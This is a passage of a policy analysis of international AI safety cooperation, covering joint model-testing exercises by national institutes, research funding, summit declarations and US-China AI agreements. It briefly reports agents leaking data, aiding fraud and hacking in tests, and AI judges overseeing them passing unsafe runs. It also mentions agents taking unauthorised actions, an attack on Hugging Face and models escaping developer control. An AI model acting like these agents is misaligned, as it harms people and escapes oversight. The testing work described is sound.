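The most developed collaboration is a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The new name fits the work fairly well, because the members mostly study how to test AI models, which is only one part of keeping those models under control.

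The network has run three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Scale | Main lesson about method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model's general knowledge, invented facts and language skills | Three institutes | Small differences in set-up change the scores |
| February 2025 | Whether models refuse harmful requests in different languages | Two models, ten languages, over 6,000 prompts | AI judges vary in reliability from language to language |
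| Third exercise | Whether AI agents leak data, help with fraud or hack | Nine languages and about 1,500 tasks, plus two hacking benchmarks | A simple pass or fail misses unsafe behaviour along the way |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1. It showed that different test settings can produce different scores for the same model. This matters a lot for international agreements, because two governments that get different scores may each suspect the other of cheating.

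The third exercise was the largest, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the institutes divided the work. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud:

1. Singapore built up a set of tasks and about 1,200 simulated tools for the agents to use. France and Kenya added tasks and tools of their own.
2. Six members translated the material into their own languages, including Kiswahili, Japanese and French.
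3. Two models attempted the tasks as agents, with few safeguards around them, so that the basic safety problems would be visible.
4. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people who knew the language reviewed those judgements.

In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of cases. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In the previous exercise, which only involved conversation, the best results had reached about 99 per cent. UK AISI warns that the dataset was small and that the two exercises used different models and topics. It is still plausible that agents would behave less safely than chatbots, since an agent that can send an email has more ways to leak a secret.

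The AI judges were a bigger problem than the languages. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and for most languages the judges were too lenient. If all the first judge's disagreements were unsafe runs that it passed as safe, a true pass rate of 40 per cent would look like 63 per cent. Companies that use AI to oversee AI need to know about errors of this size, and a tester who reads only one language would have missed some of them.

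The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the hacking tests, and members from Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the EU analysed the transcripts. Doubling the amount of text that agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no more successes. One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The agents ran into software faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do.

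The institutes therefore advised testers to check that an agent could complete every task, so that scores would be accurate. They gave this advice months before impossible tasks helped set off the attack on Hugging Face. The advice was useful, but the research behind it had not identified this risk. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew of the advice. Anyone who did probably took it as a tip about data quality, because nobody had yet seen what hundreds of agents might do when given tasks they could not complete.

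How much did working together add? Britain could have hired Kiswahili translators, so the exercise was not impossible for one country, only more expensive and probably less careful. The more lasting benefit is that nine members now know how to set up the same test in the same way. The participants that UK AISI names do not include the United States, which has the models that most need testing. (The American institute has tested models with its British counterpart, including OpenAI's o1, so it has not avoided joint work altogether.)

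The network has since turned the lessons into a first guide for independent evaluators, which members completed around the time of their 2026 Seoul meeting. It covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records and fix common faults. The Canadian institute has separately proposed that evaluators always publish their aims and methods but withhold datasets about weapons or hacking and details of new jailbreaks. This proposal is close to what rival countries could accept, though so far only friendly countries have discussed it within the network.

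### Shared funding and shared authorship

Two countries can move faster than ten because they have less to negotiate. South Korea's and Singapore's institutes have run their own test of whether agents leak sensitive data while doing realistic tasks. The test's design resembles part of the third exercise.

The main international effort to fund research on making models safer is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute set up in July 2025 with £15 million. Early backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the American foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to about £27 million and was supporting some 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 per project if divided evenly. It pays for experiments on models and for theoretical work in fields such as computational complexity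 and game theory.

The funders pool money and choose projects together, but the researchers mostly work separately. That suits finding safety methods, where several teams trying different ideas may do better than one large team. It also avoids most of the difficulties of a "CERN for AI", because nobody has to agree on a site or hand over a model. The sum is modest, though, given that CERN collects more than £27 million from its members every two weeks. The grants are also too recent to have had much chance of producing a method that developers use, and outside researchers still depend on AI companies for access to the newest models.

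Neither the network nor the fund has a Chinese government body among its members or known backers. Chinese and American scientists still work together, and Bucknall and colleagues found that no other two countries' researchers collaborate more. This is weak evidence of good relations, however, because China and the United States also have the most AI researchers. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent of the world's safety researchers were American, 20 per cent Chinese and 5 per cent British, and they chose their co-authors at random, American-Chinese papers would be four times as common as American-British ones.

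Political rivalry has not stopped American and Chinese scientists from working together on AI safety. Their work may be the only substantial body of research on the subject that the two countries have produced jointly. No agreement protects this collaboration, so either government could reduce it by refusing visas or withholding grants.

### Summits, panels and declarations

International coordination on AI safety has so far produced many more documents than joint projects. At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for dealing with severe risks. The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved the emphasis from safety to AI adoption, which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* calls a significant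 shift in narrative. China was among about 60 signatories of its closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a largely voluntary declaration.

Some of the summits and declarations had practical results. Britain used the Bletchley summit to launch its institute and to commission what became the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul, several governments said they intended their institutes to work together, and six months later three of the institutes ran the first joint test. A declaration seems to lead to research when it names a body with staff and money to do the work. Without such a body, it may lead only to another declaration the following year.

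In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess existing research on AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Neither was set up to do its own research. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States has the most advanced models, and its opposition may make it harder for the panel to obtain unpublished information, though the panel can still read published American research. Chinese President Xi Jinping, by contrast, has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI.

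Closer partners have made more specific commitments. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that they had first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities, new risks and ways of testing. They can share sensitive reports through the intelligence channels of the Five Eyes, an alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These close allies were still deciding whether to swap staff more than two years after first announcing the partnership, even though their institutes had already tested models together. This suggests that ordinary administrative effort, and not just mistrust, limits how quickly institutes can work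 together.

The newest large declaration is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which President Macron put together with leaders and AI executives, many of them joining by video. The signatories made commitments in three areas, including the ones most relevant to shared research:

- Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, building on frameworks that already exist. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds that common technical standards and tools would support it.
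- They will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The evaluations will draw on the institutes' network.
- They will strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Developers will tell the public about known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and make sure that the models can be shut down.

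Accounts of who signed the declaration differ, but the best-supported figure for the day itself is six countries and ten companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. BetaKit gives the same numbers, as does the Canadian prime minister's office, which also counts four civil-society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* includes Japan, and the Dutch government's version of the text gives nine countries and nine companies. Some of the higher country counts may include countries that attended but did not sign, since the French presidency's list of participants contains the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra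 Leone, which with the six signatories makes nine. The declaration remains open, so later signatures could change the total.

The United States did not sign the declaration, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and these missing signatories matter more than those who signed. The French presidency presents the declaration as the first in which AI companies commit to a coordinated international response. That is generous, because 16 companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul, which the new declaration cites as groundwork.

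CeSIA, a French organisation for AI safety, complains that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about rules for companies, but a repository of test results depends less on enforcement. If even a few institutes publish their results in a common format, other testers can compare methods and find mistakes, whether or not Google joins. The repository would also be the first part of the declaration to show whether the signatories meant it, because anyone could look up its contents.

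British prime minister Andy Burnham has proposed putting AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. The Canadian prime minister welcomed the proposal on 1 December 2026, according to the Arabic-language outlet El Balad (2026). Burnham has asked the UK's institute to work with industry on new international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries. Giving China practical help with testing would go well beyond any cooperation recorded so far, but Burnham has not said that he intends to include China.

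### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but published no joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have reached several other understandings since, though few have visibly been put into practice.

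| When | What they agreed | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | A pledge, with no public way to check it |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Due to meet by the end of November; status unclear |
| September 2026 | A channel for warnings about AI incidents | Not operational in mid-November; status unclear |
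| November 2026 | Humans stay involved in major military decisions, by the American account | No published rules |

The agreement of September 2026 came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met. The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, compared in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is the name. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council of an "AI Dialogue", but the White House said that the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Given this difference over terms, the two sides may also need time to agree on what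 counts as an incident.

The channel needs such a definition before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, so under Triolo's threshold the governments might exchange warnings every few days. Under Chan's, they might wait years for a warning and not know until then whether the system works.

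Triolo also points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and would then need technical staff to handle them. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, similarly wants mandatory reporting and common definitions. Mandatory reporting might also shorten the delays common under voluntary disclosure.

Such a system takes time to build, but the first signs are not encouraging. In mid-November, people briefed on the preparations said the emergency mechanism was not yet working and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, 2026). Bessent had said the talks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen would cover warnings and sharing ways to test advanced systems. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that the status of the dialogue and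 the channel was unclear in early December. It also reported that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Lower-ranking officials may have met without announcing it.

The plan to share test methods, not yet carried out, is the closest any of these talks has come to research. If it goes ahead, the two countries might do little more than exchange documents, which would be coordination rather than research, or they might each run the same test on their own models and compare results, as the institutes' network does. Running the same test would be a joint experiment, and neither country would have to show the other its models.

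On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour. Bessent later listed an understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, said that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no particular limits on military systems. The Czech outlet also asks what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might approve a whole operation once or might have to confirm every strike, which would give humans much more control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans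 in charge of military AI*.

By comparison, American and Chinese defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington and a three-day meeting in Shanghai on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea in November 2026 alone, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The maritime talks rest on a 1998 agreement, so officials know whom to call and what to discuss. Even so, a new memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because members of the Trump administration disagree about it. An AI dialogue that misses its first deadline may therefore still go ahead. Officials have another opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times.

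Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be near the most that the US-China relationship allows. He told a panel that China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Some of the race models support his view, since in them a close race gives both sides more reason to cut corners. McGuire still sees value in talks that help the governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also thinks a conversation about risk is the most realistic goal for now.

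### The objections on each side

Beijing's main complaint is that the United States talks about cooperation while trying to hold China back. Asked about an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in mid-November, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Six of the ten members of the institutes' network signed that declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. Nobody has shown that the network has anything to do with supply chains, but Chinese officials could easily conclude from the overlapping membership that both groups exist to keep China out.

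American officials know about this suspicion. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, which Chinese officials may interpret as a more polite description of the same goal.

Chip controls provide concrete grounds for the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China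 could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to develop their own.

The first objection in Washington is that the American lead itself provides safety. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This argument has some force for defence, since a better model can find and repair software flaws before an attacker's model exploits them. But the lead does little to reduce the danger that an American model escapes American control, and the best-documented incidents of 2026 were of that kind. Withholding a safety method from China also doesn't protect anyone from a badly controlled Chinese model. Bessent himself treats competition and safety as compatible, since he said that the military understanding would hold regardless of the race.

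Trump's second objection is to global rules. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control and stifle AI, though he also called for caution about its dangers, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He and Xi are far apart on rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presents them, but shared research does not regulate anybody. Consistent with this distinction, the administration has stayed in the institutes' network while voting against the UN panel, though it took no visible part in the network's largest exercise.

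Chinese experts have raised an objection that sounds rather like Trump's. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both still supported cooperation with the United States on safety. Perhaps the best reason for it came from the panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who warned that even the developers of the most advanced models might not foresee that a model was about to exceed its limits, The Free Press Journal reports.

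Accusations of copying are harder to set aside, because copying requires the same access that testers need. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. Safety testers also send a model many questions and keep the answers, so an American company might reasonably fear that a joint test would let its partners copy its model.

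Testing involves far fewer exchanges, though. An agent that attempted all 1,500 tasks from the network's third exercise in all nine languages would make 13,500 attempts. At ten exchanges per attempt, that is 135,000 exchanges, less than 1 per cent of the number Anthropic says the three developers took. A small set of well-chosen answers can still be valuable, particularly if the testers have removed a model's safeguards. Countries could avoid most of this problem by limiting the number of questions, each running the test on its own models and sharing only the scores.
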